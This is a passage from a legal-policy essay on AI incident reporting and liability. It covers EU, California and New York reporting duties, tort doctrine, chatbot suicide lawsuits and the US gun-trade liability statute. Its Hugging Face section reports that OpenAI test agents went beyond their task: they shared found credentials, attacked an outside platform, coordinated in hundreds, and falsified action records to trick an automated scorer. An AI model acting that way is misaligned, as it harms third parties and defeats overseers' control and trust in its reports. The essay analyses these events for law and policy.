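It is less clear whether the definition covers a criminal's use of a system that works perfectly. Nothing has malfunctioned, so the definition covers the event only if it counts as an "incident of an AI system". A developer could argue that fraud committed with a chatbot is an incident of the fraudster, not of the AI system. The broader reading seems better, because otherwise the word "incident" would add almost nothing to "malfunctioning". The European Commission (2025) also writes in its draft guidance that incident monitoring under the Act seeks to align with the framework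 of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's definition of an AI incident expressly includes harm from the use of a system.

*Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to report a serious incident once it has established a causal link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is normally 15 days after the developer becomes aware of the incident, but ten days for a death and two for disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. Reports go to national market surveillance authorities, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains. The article was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it will probably have little practical effect before the postponed high-risk rules begin to apply in December 2027.

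Article 55 separately requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Commission's draft guidance does not cover this duty, but the Code of Practice does, and companies that sign it accept deadlines of two to 15 days.

### The money-making agent under the three laws

In California and New York, whether the developer must report a theft depends first on the size of the loss and only then on the cause. If the agent steals $50 million from bank accounts and hurts no one, the developer does not have to report it in any version of the scenario, unless the agent also deceived the developer. The table therefore uses a loss of more than $1 billion. The other assumptions about the agent and its developer are unchanged, and the agent is not a high-risk system.

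| Version | California (15 days) and New York (72 hours) | EU (to the AI Office) |
|---|---|---|
| The user orders the hacking | Only if the user left the agent without meaningful supervision | Yes, if a criminal's use counts as an "incident" of the system |
| The user only asks for money | Probably, but the user's occasional checks might count as oversight | Yes |
| The agent pursues its own goal | Yes, because it acted unsupervised or evaded control | Yes |

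With a loss of $50 million, the EU column would hardly change, since a theft of that size is presumably serious harm to property.

In the two American states, a crime committed with an AI system enters the official records if the criminal leaves the system to act by itself, but not if the criminal directs it closely. This makes some sense as a way to detect AI systems that act by themselves, but less as a way to find out what damage frontier models can do, because a billion-dollar theft under human direction would also be important evidence of that.

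### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, is the best real test so far, because it had a victim and no malicious user. The most detailed independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another research group, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI published its own findings on the same day as METR, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

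OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. Each agent had to break into a test program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible to solve this way. OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI relied on an isolated environment to contain the models.

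OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. The main events were as follows:

- On 8 July, agents, mostly ones with impossible tasks, began to exchange messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.
- On 10 July, one agent found working login details for Hugging Face and shared them with the others.
- On 11 July, the attack began in earnest. About 700 agents took part in all. Of 533 that had already been exchanging messages for some hours, more than 90% quickly joined.
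- On 13 July, the agents lost their access to Hugging Face.

Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions. It detected and stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

OpenAI first said that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. METR found that they did it mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the required data, but they expected the scorer to reject it unless they had obtained it in the permitted way. OpenAI had never switched on that check.

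No one had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Their instructions allowed them to exploit only the specified weakness, and they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents had falsified records of actions. All the examples METR found were small tests, and the stated aim was always to trick the scorer, not the human staff.

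These numbers are rougher than they look. OpenAI chose the period to investigate and excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards. METR also had to leave much of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a released OpenAI model that ran about 5% of the attacking agents. An unreleased research model ran the rest. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but could not rule them out.

The attack was a malfunction by the definitions in the *International AI Safety Report*, since nobody intended it. But people had told the agents to hack and had removed the filters, and the agents went beyond their orders. This is the same as the case of the criminal whose agent robs ten extra banks, except that there was no malice.

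### Whether OpenAI had to report it

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson later added that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

Three of the four categories did not apply because nobody died or suffered bodily injury, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Arnold and Llerena examined the fourth, deception of the developer, in July, before METR's findings came out. They were unsure whether it applied because every part of the definition was open to dispute.

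One question is whether the agents deceived OpenAI at all. In July there was no public evidence that they had tried to hide anything. METR's later finding about falsified records makes deception much more plausible. A lawyer for OpenAI could argue that fooling an automated scorer is not the same as fooling the company, but that argument is rather weak because the scorer was the company's own tool.

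SB 53 also has an exception for evaluations, but it covers only an evaluation designed to elicit the deception in question. Arnold and Llerena point out that OpenAI's evaluation was designed to elicit hacking in a controlled environment. KQED reported that SB 53 expressly excludes this kind of evaluation, which is broader than the law's wording.

Arnold and Llerena consider the last part the hardest to satisfy, that the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". They think an intrusion with little financial damage is far less serious than mass injury or a billion-dollar loss. But the list of catastrophic risks includes unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of the developer's control, and both had just happened on a small scale. Hundreds of agents had also cooperated for days without permission. After METR's report, the argument for a duty to report looks at least as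 strong as the argument against it, but a company can hardly assess such an incident within 15 days.

The RAISE Act was not yet in force, and it uses the same definition, so it would raise the same arguments. In the EU, Article 73 did not apply because this was not a high-risk system on the market. Whether Article 55 applied is less clear. Its exemption for research models probably covers the unreleased model, but GPT-5.6 Sol was already public, so if OpenAI offered it in Europe, the duty to report may have depended on one attacker in twenty. The harm would also have to be serious. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, requires serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, to be reported within five days.

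OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident and told Bloomberg that it had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities. But its disclosure came after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion, and OpenAI could choose what to include.

SB 53 did not require a report mainly because the law requires severe harm and, secondarily, proof of deception. The split between misuse and malfunction mattered little. If a human criminal had used GPT-5.6 Sol to break into Hugging Face in the same way and with the same damage, SB 53 would not have required a report either.

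### The wording of a better trigger

The phrase "no meaningful human oversight" would be a problem even if legislators lowered the harm threshold. Almost every company monitors its agents in some way. After an attack, the company can say that its monitoring was meaningful but failed, or that an employee could have intervened at any time. The worse the oversight was, the more reason the company has to describe it as adequate, and at that stage only the company has the evidence.

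One alternative is to grade autonomy, say from 0 to 10, and require a report above 6. Companies would have to be more specific than they are under a test of "meaningful" oversight. But they would argue about whether an agent scored 6 or 7 instead of whether oversight was meaningful, and they might need weeks of investigation to work out the score. If the deadline runs from the day the company "discovers" a reportable incident, it is hard to say whether that is the day of the attack, the day someone notices it, or the day the investigation puts the score at 7. Death and injury are crude triggers, but it is usually clear when they have occurred.

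Arnold and Llerena make a similar objection to the present deception test. Checking its conditions often requires the information that a report is supposed to produce. They want companies to report the events that would most change the understanding of risk, such as unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, or security failures. Loss of control and deception would be sufficient for a report but not necessary. The duty would be light for this broad class of events and heavier for a narrow one, and a regulator could adjust the boundary by rule. Companies could first send a simple notice and give the details later, or combine less urgent incidents in periodic reports.

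California could handle thousands of incident reports a year, but only if someone sorts them well enough that a serious case does not go unread among trivial ones. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in a suit over the attack. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, in a case that four organisations brought against several AI companies, cites press reports that the companies were investigating thousands of such events. Eighty reports a year would be easy to handle. Three thousand, at two hours each, would take 6,000 hours, or the working time of three or four officials.

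A broad trigger could also discourage companies from looking for incidents, since a company that does not monitor its agents will find few to report. SB 53 has the same weakness. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

The most workable trigger for a report is probably an event that a company can recognise on the day it happens, without first deciding on the cause or the degree of autonomy, such as an AI system entering another organisation's computers without permission. This covers the criminal's agent, the agent that only had orders to make money, and OpenAI's test. The report itself should include the company's first estimate of the degree of human control, which the company can correct later. This estimate can help officials decide which cases to investigate first. A list of such events will miss kinds of harm that nobody has thought of, so it would still need a general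 clause to cover them, and that clause would be vague.

OpenAI itself has asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Legislators have little official evidence to draw on. Only from January 2027 must the Office of Emergency Services produce annual anonymised summaries of the incidents it has reviewed, and the individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The first summary may not settle this, because a low number of reports could mean that there were few incidents, that the definition excluded most of them, or that companies did not report them.

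## How courts decide between user misuse and a defective system

A person harmed by an AI system usually has to sue to be compensated. The court works through a series of questions about the developer and its product, rather than first classing the harm as misuse or malfunction. The parties raise those categories as arguments along the way. The developer argues that someone misused the system, while the victim argues that the system failed so badly that the failure itself is evidence of fault. Both can be true of the same event, and the developer may still be liable.

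### The steps of a claim

If the account holders whose money the agent stole sue its developer for negligence in a US court, they must prove every element of the claim to win.

The account holders must first show that the developer owed them a duty of care. Anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has such a duty, but the duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss is much narrower. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that this rule could complicate a claim over funds stolen from a bank. The account holders might therefore lose at this first step in all three versions of the story, even the one in which the agent pursued its own goal. If the agent had shut down a hospital's computers and a patient had died, the patient's family would not have this problem.

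Victims must next prove a breach of that duty or, if they sue under product liability instead, a defect. California's standard jury instructions are fairly favorable to victims who challenge a product's design. Once the victims show that the design was a substantial factor in their harm, they win unless the manufacturer proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

Much of what an AI model does is hard to call "design". A developer that instructs its chatbot to please the user has made a design choice, but developers discover many of a model's tendencies only after training it. Ramakrishnan argues that jurors who have to look for "an alternative design" may overlook the more useful question of how well the company tested the model. American courts also disagree on whether software is a product. In 2023, a federal court in California treated some features of social media platforms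 as products. A California state court held that year that the platforms were not products, but it let the negligence claims proceed.

Victims must also prove causation, which means showing that the harm would not have happened if the developer had been careful. If the developer skipped a safety test, the victims have to show what the test would have revealed and that the developer would have acted on it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for advanced AI, expects this requirement to defeat many claims because the models are so opaque.

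Ramakrishnan argues that when the defendant's fault is clear, judges often relax the requirement to prove that it caused the harm. In a 1962 case, a sailor went overboard, and the crew didn't notice he was missing until more than five hours after he was last seen. The captain made no attempt to rescue him. A search might well have been useless, but the appeals court awarded full damages.

### The misuse defence

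A developer can raise misuse at several of these steps. It can argue that it had no reason to guard against such a use, so there was no breach or defect, or that the user's act broke the chain of causation. If the person suing misused the system, the developer can argue that this person was partly to blame.

In much of US law, foreseeable misuse does not free the manufacturer from liability. California's standard jury instruction on product misuse requires the manufacturer to prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable and should count as the sole cause of the harm. Standing on a kitchen chair to change a light bulb is misuse, for example, but it is not extraordinary. The victim's own foreseeable misuse may still reduce the damages, but a victim is not at fault for a stranger's misuse. The account holders, for instance, are not at fault for what the agent's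 user typed.

Foreseeability alone does not make the maker liable. The victim still has to prove a breach or a defect, and for some ordinary sales the courts do not even recognise a duty. Car dealers can foresee that some customers will drive badly, but courts have held that they need not check whether a buyer has a valid licence. Courts expect more care when the thing is more dangerous. In 2008 the Florida Supreme Court held that an organisation that kept anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill, even though such a killing would be deliberate and not a laboratory accident.

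### The malfunction inference

When an accident is of a kind that rarely happens unless someone was careless, a court may let the jury infer carelessness from the accident alone. Lawyers call this *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". In a 1944 California case, a Coca-Cola bottle exploded in a waitress's hand. The court allowed the jury to infer negligence even though she could not know what had gone wrong at the bottling plant. Many states have a similar rule in product liability that treats an obvious malfunction as evidence of a defect.

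The inference gets the victim's case to a jury, which may still decide for the company. An older version of the rule applies only if the defendant had exclusive control of the thing that caused the injury. Ramakrishnan thinks this test is little help with AI models, because a developer's control over a model doesn't show whether the developer was careful. A newer version fits better because it requires instead that the accident be of a kind that ordinarily results from negligence by people in the defendant's position.

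It is harder to tell whether an AI model has failed than whether a bottle has, because a wrong diagnosis may be either a malfunction or a reasonable guess. Ramakrishnan would apply the inference to a medical chatbot that invents plainly false information, but not to one that suggests a plausible diagnosis that is wrong. A doctor can make the second kind of error without being negligent, and the company behind a chatbot that makes it may not be negligent either.

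### Ramakrishnan's argument

Ramakrishnan wants negligence to be the main basis of developers' liability, and he begins by rejecting the simplest alternative, strict liability for all misuse. Suppose a model teaches a beginner to program so well that he breaks into a cryptocurrency wallet and steals the contents. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer would have to pay because the beginner could not have done it without the model. Ramakrishnan thinks virtually every court would refuse to order this, which seems right, since the model did only what a good human teacher would have done.

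He gives a similar example of a criminal who uses an efficient email-sending tool to spread malicious software. A general-purpose model has so many possible uses that its developer cannot foresee or insure against every abuse. A developer that had to pay for every abuse would withhold useful features as well.

Some scholars would limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan objects that American courts have generally refused to apply that kind of liability to sellers of dangerous things, such as guns, reasoning that the danger lies in how people use them. He adds that it is hard to say which capabilities are abnormally dangerous. One model can attack a power grid by itself, another can find weaknesses in sophisticated code, and a third can find them only in simple code. The relevant difference is how much risk each creates, and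 a court that weighs that risk is doing what negligence law requires anyway. In effect, he argues for judging capabilities by degree of risk instead of by category, although he presents this as a defence of the old doctrine of negligence.

He calls it indefensible to excuse developers from liability for misuse. But he leaves open how far their liability should go, and he expects judges to dismiss many weak claims early.

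For clear failures, he proposes an easier route, the "behavioral malfunction" doctrine. If a chatbot urges a user to commit suicide, or confirms a psychotic man's belief that his mother is plotting to kill him, the victim's side should be able to reach a jury by showing what the chatbot did, without internal documents or an expert witness to prove a breach. The expert exemption matters because many of the best experts used to work for the AI companies, or depend on them for access to models, and may not want to testify. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care.

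Ramakrishnan suggests several ways to define such a malfunction:

- The behaviour would be a crime or an intentional tort (a deliberate wrong such as fraud) if a human did it.
- The behaviour violates clear and specific expectations of safety in society.
- The behaviour contradicts the developer's own specific intentions, or intentions that it was negligent not to have.

The last definition could penalize developers for setting ambitious safety aims. Developers tend to write these aims as prohibitions, such as "never help with self-harm", so every harmful answer contradicts the developer's intentions and counts as a malfunction. A company with twenty strict prohibitions would have more malfunctions than one with three vague ones, even if the first company's model was safer. The first two definitions avoid this problem.

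Scale is a difficulty for all three. Suppose a careful company's chatbot encourages a suicidal user in one of every 10 million conversations, and a careless company's in one of every million. In a billion conversations, the careful company would have about 100 such failures and the careless one about 1,000. Both would have victims, so a single terrible conversation is weak evidence of whether the company was careful. The failure rate is much better evidence, but usually only the developer knows it. That is a good reason to adopt the stronger version of the doctrine, because a developer that has to prove it was careful will want to disclose its failure rate.

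Weil has a different worry about negligence. He argues that if current science cannot predict or prevent a harmful behaviour, no court can name the precaution that the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing a model despite a large unexplained risk can itself be negligent. He found no case in which an AI developer defended itself by claiming that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers said instead that they had taken reasonable precautions, perhaps because a jury would be unlikely to accept unpredictability as an excuse for harm from a product they chose to sell.

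### Harm from models that nobody sold

Many scholars would rather treat clear failures as product defects, which would make a new negligence doctrine unnecessary. Ramakrishnan is open to this but points out that product liability applies only to products that someone sells or distributes. A company might, for example, use its own unreleased model as a sales agent on message boards. If the agent confirms a man's delusions about his brother and the man attacks the brother, the brother has no product liability claim because the company never sold or distributed the model. The same gap exists if thieves steal a model's weights from a careless developer, or if the developer lends a copy to an outside tester without checking who works there.

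A court could stretch the meaning of "distribution", but a hobbyist who built a free app on a free model might then be liable for the model's defects, because product liability generally covers everyone in the chain that passes on a defective product. Negligence covers all these situations without this side effect, because it depends on the company's conduct and does not require a sale.

Existing tort law does not cover every loss. Ramakrishnan describes a model that repeatedly gets into someone's database without damaging it, leaving the owner to spend heavily on investigation and protection with no remedy in tort. This closely resembles what happened to Hugging Face when OpenAI's internal test went wrong. To fill the gap, he proposes that developers have a duty to take care not to create and release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it. The agents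 in the Hugging Face incident escaped from a test, so a court would have to extend this duty to unreleased models to cover such a case.

There is some precedent for such a duty. In 2023 New York's highest court allowed a negligent-supervision claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider, although the loss was purely financial. This reform matters more than the malfunction doctrine for the account holders in the running example, because an easier way to prove a breach doesn't help them if the developer owed them no duty.

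### Whether the two categories return

Ramakrishnan's examples suggest that this scheme differs from the old binary, even though it also requires ordinary proof for most claims and offers a shortcut for malfunctions. In one example, a chatbot begins to encourage a user to commit suicide, and he thinks the family should plausibly recover without proving fault. In the other, a lawyer truthfully tells the chatbot that he is researching AI liability. The chatbot discusses hypothetical cases with him and supplies factual information, which he later uses to end his life. Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would hold the developer strictly liable.

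The two cases differ in how plainly wrong the chatbot's behaviour was, given what the user had told it. The user's malice cannot explain the difference, because neither user tricked the system or meant to harm anyone else.

Cases that fall between misuse and malfunction are harder. A suicidal teenager might falsely tell an AI system that he is a researcher, then over several weeks write things that no researcher would write. The system's failure to detect the deception is excusable after one message and probably not after a thousand, but there is no particular message at which the conversation becomes a malfunction. Ramakrishnan would allow a claim if the developer had failed to install readily available monitoring that would have detected strong signs of distress, though he says courts should perhaps set a high bar for such claims.

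A judge would still have to decide whether the behaviour was a clear enough malfunction for the shortcut, but much less would depend on the answer than under a statute that made developers pay only for malfunctions. A family that cannot use the shortcut can still try to prove negligence in the ordinary way, and a developer that loses on this question can still persuade the jury that it was careful. The main harm from a wrong answer is the expense of proof, which can be decisive for a family without money. Ramakrishnan himself recognises that this burden may deter people from suing.

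Misuse and malfunction also overlap. A user who orders the agent to hack the banks has misused it, but the agent has also malfunctioned under the first of Ramakrishnan's definitions, because hacking would be a crime if a human did it. The programming tutor has not malfunctioned, because the student did the hacking himself. The definition therefore separates a system that commits the wrongful act from one that only helps a person commit it.

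For AI agents, that line is better than one based on the user's intention, since it does not excuse the developer merely because a criminal gave the order. It becomes weak when an agent writes the whole attack and leaves only the final step to the user. A court could address this by drawing a stronger inference the larger the agent's part in the act, and juries who weigh circumstantial evidence probably already do something similar.

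### The European rules on defective products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, though it exempts free and open-source software outside commercial activity. European courts will therefore mostly avoid arguments over whether a chatbot is a product, which US courts have to settle before they can apply the law of defects.

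A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider all the circumstances, including the product's reasonably foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning after release. According to the recitals, foreseeable use includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a lapse of concentration by someone operating a machine, or the predictable behaviour of children. This probably covers a lonely teenager who confides in a chatbot against its terms of service. It may not cover a gang that spends a week breaking the chatbot's safeguards, even if the developer expected gangs to try.

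This is narrower than the AI Act, under which developers of high-risk systems have to consider foreseeable misuse whether or not the user behaved reasonably. A developer might thus have to guard against a crime under the Act without owing damages for it under the Directive. The presumptions in the Directive reduce the difference. Unless the manufacturer proves otherwise, the court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

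- The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence as the Directive requires.
- The product breaks mandatory safety rules that were meant to prevent the kind of harm that the victim suffered.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances.

A victim who can show a breach of the AI Act's safety requirements may therefore not need to argue whether the criminal's misuse was reasonable. A further presumption helps victims when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, if they can show that the system was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the damage.

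The European recitals illustrate obvious malfunction with an exploding glass bottle, the same kind of accident that California judges considered in 1944. The European rule is stronger because the court must presume the defect until the manufacturer rebuts it, whereas a US jury may infer fault from the explosion but does not have to.

The wording also combines misuse and malfunction in one test, since a malfunction counts only if the use was foreseeable or the circumstances were ordinary. A developer facing this presumption will reply that the user was doing something bizarre. In mixed cases, the argument will be about foreseeability, as it is in the United States. The manufacturer does not owe the victim less just because a criminal contributed to the harm.

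The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so the account holders would probably get nothing from it under any version of the facts. They would have to rely on national negligence law. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made such fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

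### What the parties have argued so far

The most open use of the misuse defence is in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued in a San Francisco court on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and gave him specific instructions, and that OpenAI cut months of safety testing to one week to launch the model a day before a Google release.

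In its answer of 25 November 2025, OpenAI contests nearly every step of the claim. On breach, it says it tested the model thoroughly and the model passed. On causation, it says the death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It adds that the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. OpenAI also blames the death, "in whole or in part", on his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", as quoted by PC Gamer.

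Under California's instruction, unforeseeable use is the only item in that list that could defeat the whole claim, but it is also the hardest to believe. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, which shows that the company had considered such use. The hundred referrals to help are evidence of some care, but also evidence that the danger was visible. The words "in part" may be more useful to OpenAI, because they allow the jury to reduce the damages.

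The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that Adam had used the chatbot "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). On his account, the product was dangerous because it worked as OpenAI had built it, which is not a malfunction in the everyday sense. If the law recognized only misuse and malfunction, the family's main complaint would fit neither.

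In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued the maker of a chatbot in October 2024, alleging that the chatbot had drawn her 14-year-old son into an emotional and sexualised relationship that led to his suicide. The company asked the federal court to dismiss the case, relying mainly on free speech and little on the boy's conduct. In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed and treated the chatbot as a product, the first such ruling in a major case of this kind. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle this and four related cases, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective.

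*First County Bank v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco on 11 December 2025 on behalf of a dead woman's estate, is closer to a true mixed case. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT confirmed her son's delusion that she was conspiring against him, and that he killed her as a result. It also alleges that Microsoft approved the model's release knowing that OpenAI had cut the safety testing short. If the allegations are true, a crime and a system failure both contributed to the death. OpenAI could blame the son, but it could hardly argue that the victim broke the terms of service, because the claim does not depend on her having used ChatGPT. Whether the killing broke the chain of causation would again depend on what OpenAI could have foreseen. Ramakrishnan, whose article is recent enough to cover the Hugging Face attack, cites no judgment in this case or in *Raine*.

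The disputes over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, are about users who, in January 2026, were intentionally making sexualised images of real people without their consent. Ashley St. Clair, who alleges that Grok produced such images of her, sued on 15 January, and her case went to a federal court in New York. California's attorney general opened an investigation the same month.

Musk wrote publicly that Grok generates images only when users ask, and that xAI would fix the bug if someone's manipulated prompts produced something unexpected. He used both categories to defend the company, treating ordinary requests as the users' responsibility and anything else as a technical fault that xAI would repair. Neither explanation addresses St. Clair's central allegation, that xAI had released an image tool that made this easy. The EU's new ban on such systems targets the decision to release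 them.

In *California v. OpenAI*, the state objects to the language of malfunction. It sued on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. In the complaint, the California Attorney General dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI was testing models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of its more than 80 losses of control, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Those earlier incidents matter legally because each one made the next easier to foresee.

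An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that California's suit seemed to single out the company over "misaligned model activity", a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This is a risky legal defence because, if every major lab has identified the problem, OpenAI could foresee it.

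The state relies on the Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which is interference with rights that a community shares. It wants court orders, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, but it is not seeking damages for Hugging Face. The penalties would come to $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, if the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, but could run into billions if it counted every customer whom OpenAI had misled about safety.

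In November 2026, four nonprofit organisations sued several AI companies under the same Unfair Competition Law, seeking an injunction. Such claims avoid much of the argument over misuse and malfunction because they challenge a company's general practices and do not depend on who caused a particular injury. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) discusses eight new complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs.

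## Statutes that grant or deny liability by category

A judge in an ordinary negligence case can treat a user's crime as one of several causes of the harm. Some statutes remove that option by exempting a company from liability for a whole category of harm, so the victim's compensation depends on how the event is categorized. An American gun law is the clearest example in force, and one prominent proposal for AI would work in a similar way.

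### The gun-trade statute

The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 bars people from suing companies that make or sell guns and ammunition for harm "resulting from the criminal or unlawful misuse" of a gun, whether the person suing or someone else misused it. Breaking any statute, ordinance or regulation on the use of guns counts as unlawful misuse.

There are six exceptions. For example, victims may still sue a seller who should have known that a customer was likely to use the gun dangerously, or a company that knowingly broke a law on gun sales and so helped cause the harm. They may also sue over defects in design or manufacture if the gun was being used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way.

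So far the act simply separates misuse from malfunction, but it also has a rule for cases that involve both. If "a volitional act that constituted a criminal offense" caused the gun to fire, the court must treat that act as the "sole proximate cause" of the injury, meaning the only cause that matters for liability. This applies however much a defect contributed to the injury.

### How a child's accident became a crime

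In May 2001, 13-year-old Billy Swan found his father's Beretta pistol. He took out the magazine and thought this had unloaded the gun, but one round was still in the chamber. While playing, he pointed the pistol at his friend Josh Adames, pulled the trigger and killed him.

A magazine disconnect, invented in 1910, stops a pistol from firing when the magazine is out. According to the Illinois Supreme Court's *Adames v. Sheahan* (2009), Beretta's witnesses agreed that it would have prevented the death and added at most $10 to the price of a $500 gun. They said there was no market demand for it on this model. Most police forces preferred pistols without it, because an officer who accidentally released the magazine would be unable to fire. An expert for Josh's parents cited a survey in which about 35% of 1,200 people either thought a pistol could not fire without its magazine or did not know.

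The parents sued Beretta. A lower court rejected their design claim on ordinary grounds, holding that the pistol was not unreasonably dangerous, but it would have let a jury decide whether Beretta had failed to warn users. The Illinois Supreme Court used the 2005 act to end that claim too. It reasoned as follows:

- The shooting was criminal misuse. A juvenile court had found that Billy committed involuntary manslaughter, and the act requires neither a conviction nor an intention to do harm.
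- Billy's act was volitional because he chose to pull the trigger, even though he did not expect a bullet.
- The parents could not argue that the poor warnings were a second cause. The act does not ask whether the crime was the only cause. It orders the court to treat it as the only one.

The US Supreme Court refused to hear the parents' appeal, as Insurance Journal (2009) reported.

In a Pennsylvania case with very similar facts, the victim's family argued that the act does not bar mixed cases, in which criminal misuse is only one cause of the harm. They relied on the act's list of purposes, which mentions harm "solely caused" by criminal misuse. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court rejected this argument in March 2025 because the operative rule uses the words "resulting from", and a statement of purpose cannot narrow a clear rule. The court added that the family's reading would make some of the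 exceptions pointless, since they would permit suits that the act had never barred.

Kansas went further in the same year. A man in a car at a red light wanted to show a friend that he could take his pistol apart. He removed the magazine, pulled the trigger, which he thought was a necessary step, and shot the friend in the legs. The Federalist Society's *Kansas Supreme Court Clarifies Statutory Immunity for Firearm Sellers* (2025) explains that firing a gun on a public road is a crime in Kansas even without a guilty mind. That crime was enough to bar the friend's suit over the pistol's missing safety features.

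These cases look odd beside others in Everytown Law's *VII. Product Defect Exception*, a guide for lawyers who sue the gun industry.

| Who or what fired the gun | Did the act bar the suit? |
|---|---|
| A 13-year-old who thought the gun was unloaded (Illinois, 2009) | Yes |
| An adult taking his gun apart on a public road (Kansas, 2025) | Yes |
| A man with a felony conviction, handling a stolen gun in unknown circumstances (Massachusetts, 2012) | Yes |
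| A three-year-old in the back seat of his father's car (California, 2012) | No |
| Pistols that allegedly went off without anyone pulling the trigger (several suits) | Generally no |

The California child was too young to commit a crime, and the court held that his father's careless storage of the gun was too remote from the shot to count. In the first four cases, the result depended more on the age, criminal record or location of the person holding the pistol than on the pistol itself. A Pennsylvania judge, quoted in *Gustafson v. Springfield*, complained that the tie-breaker leaves the exception for defects "toothless". That describes mixed cases well but goes a little too far, since the exception still applies in the last two rows.

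### The defence of the gun rule

The act's supporters want to protect a lawful trade from the cost of other people's crimes. After the Illinois ruling, NRA-ILA (2009), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, said that blaming manufacturers for criminal acts "is not the way we do things in America". The act's stated purposes include keeping guns available for hunting and self-defence, preventing unreasonable burdens on commerce, and leaving regulation of the industry to legislatures.

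This argument is persuasive for deliberate shootings with a gun that worked. The manufacturer would probably win most such cases anyway, but it would have to pay lawyers in every one, and a clear bar lets a judge dismiss them early. The US Supreme Court ended Mexico's suit against American gun companies this way in June 2025, holding unanimously that the act barred it, according to SCOTUSblog's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*.

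The defence is weaker for accidents. Beretta had a respectable reason for leaving out the magazine disconnect, and it won the design claim without the act. The act's only effect was to stop a jury from hearing about the warnings. The rule isn't very predictable here either. Everytown Law describes the few published decisions on defects as contradictory, and a company cannot know whether the child in its next accident will be three or thirteen.

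A discussion draft from the Office of Senator Curtis (2026) would remove some of this doubt by barring more suits. The exception for defects would apply only if the gun was "being lawfully used", and the tie-breaker would apply if the shooter's act "meets the elements of a criminal offense".

### A safe harbour for certified developers

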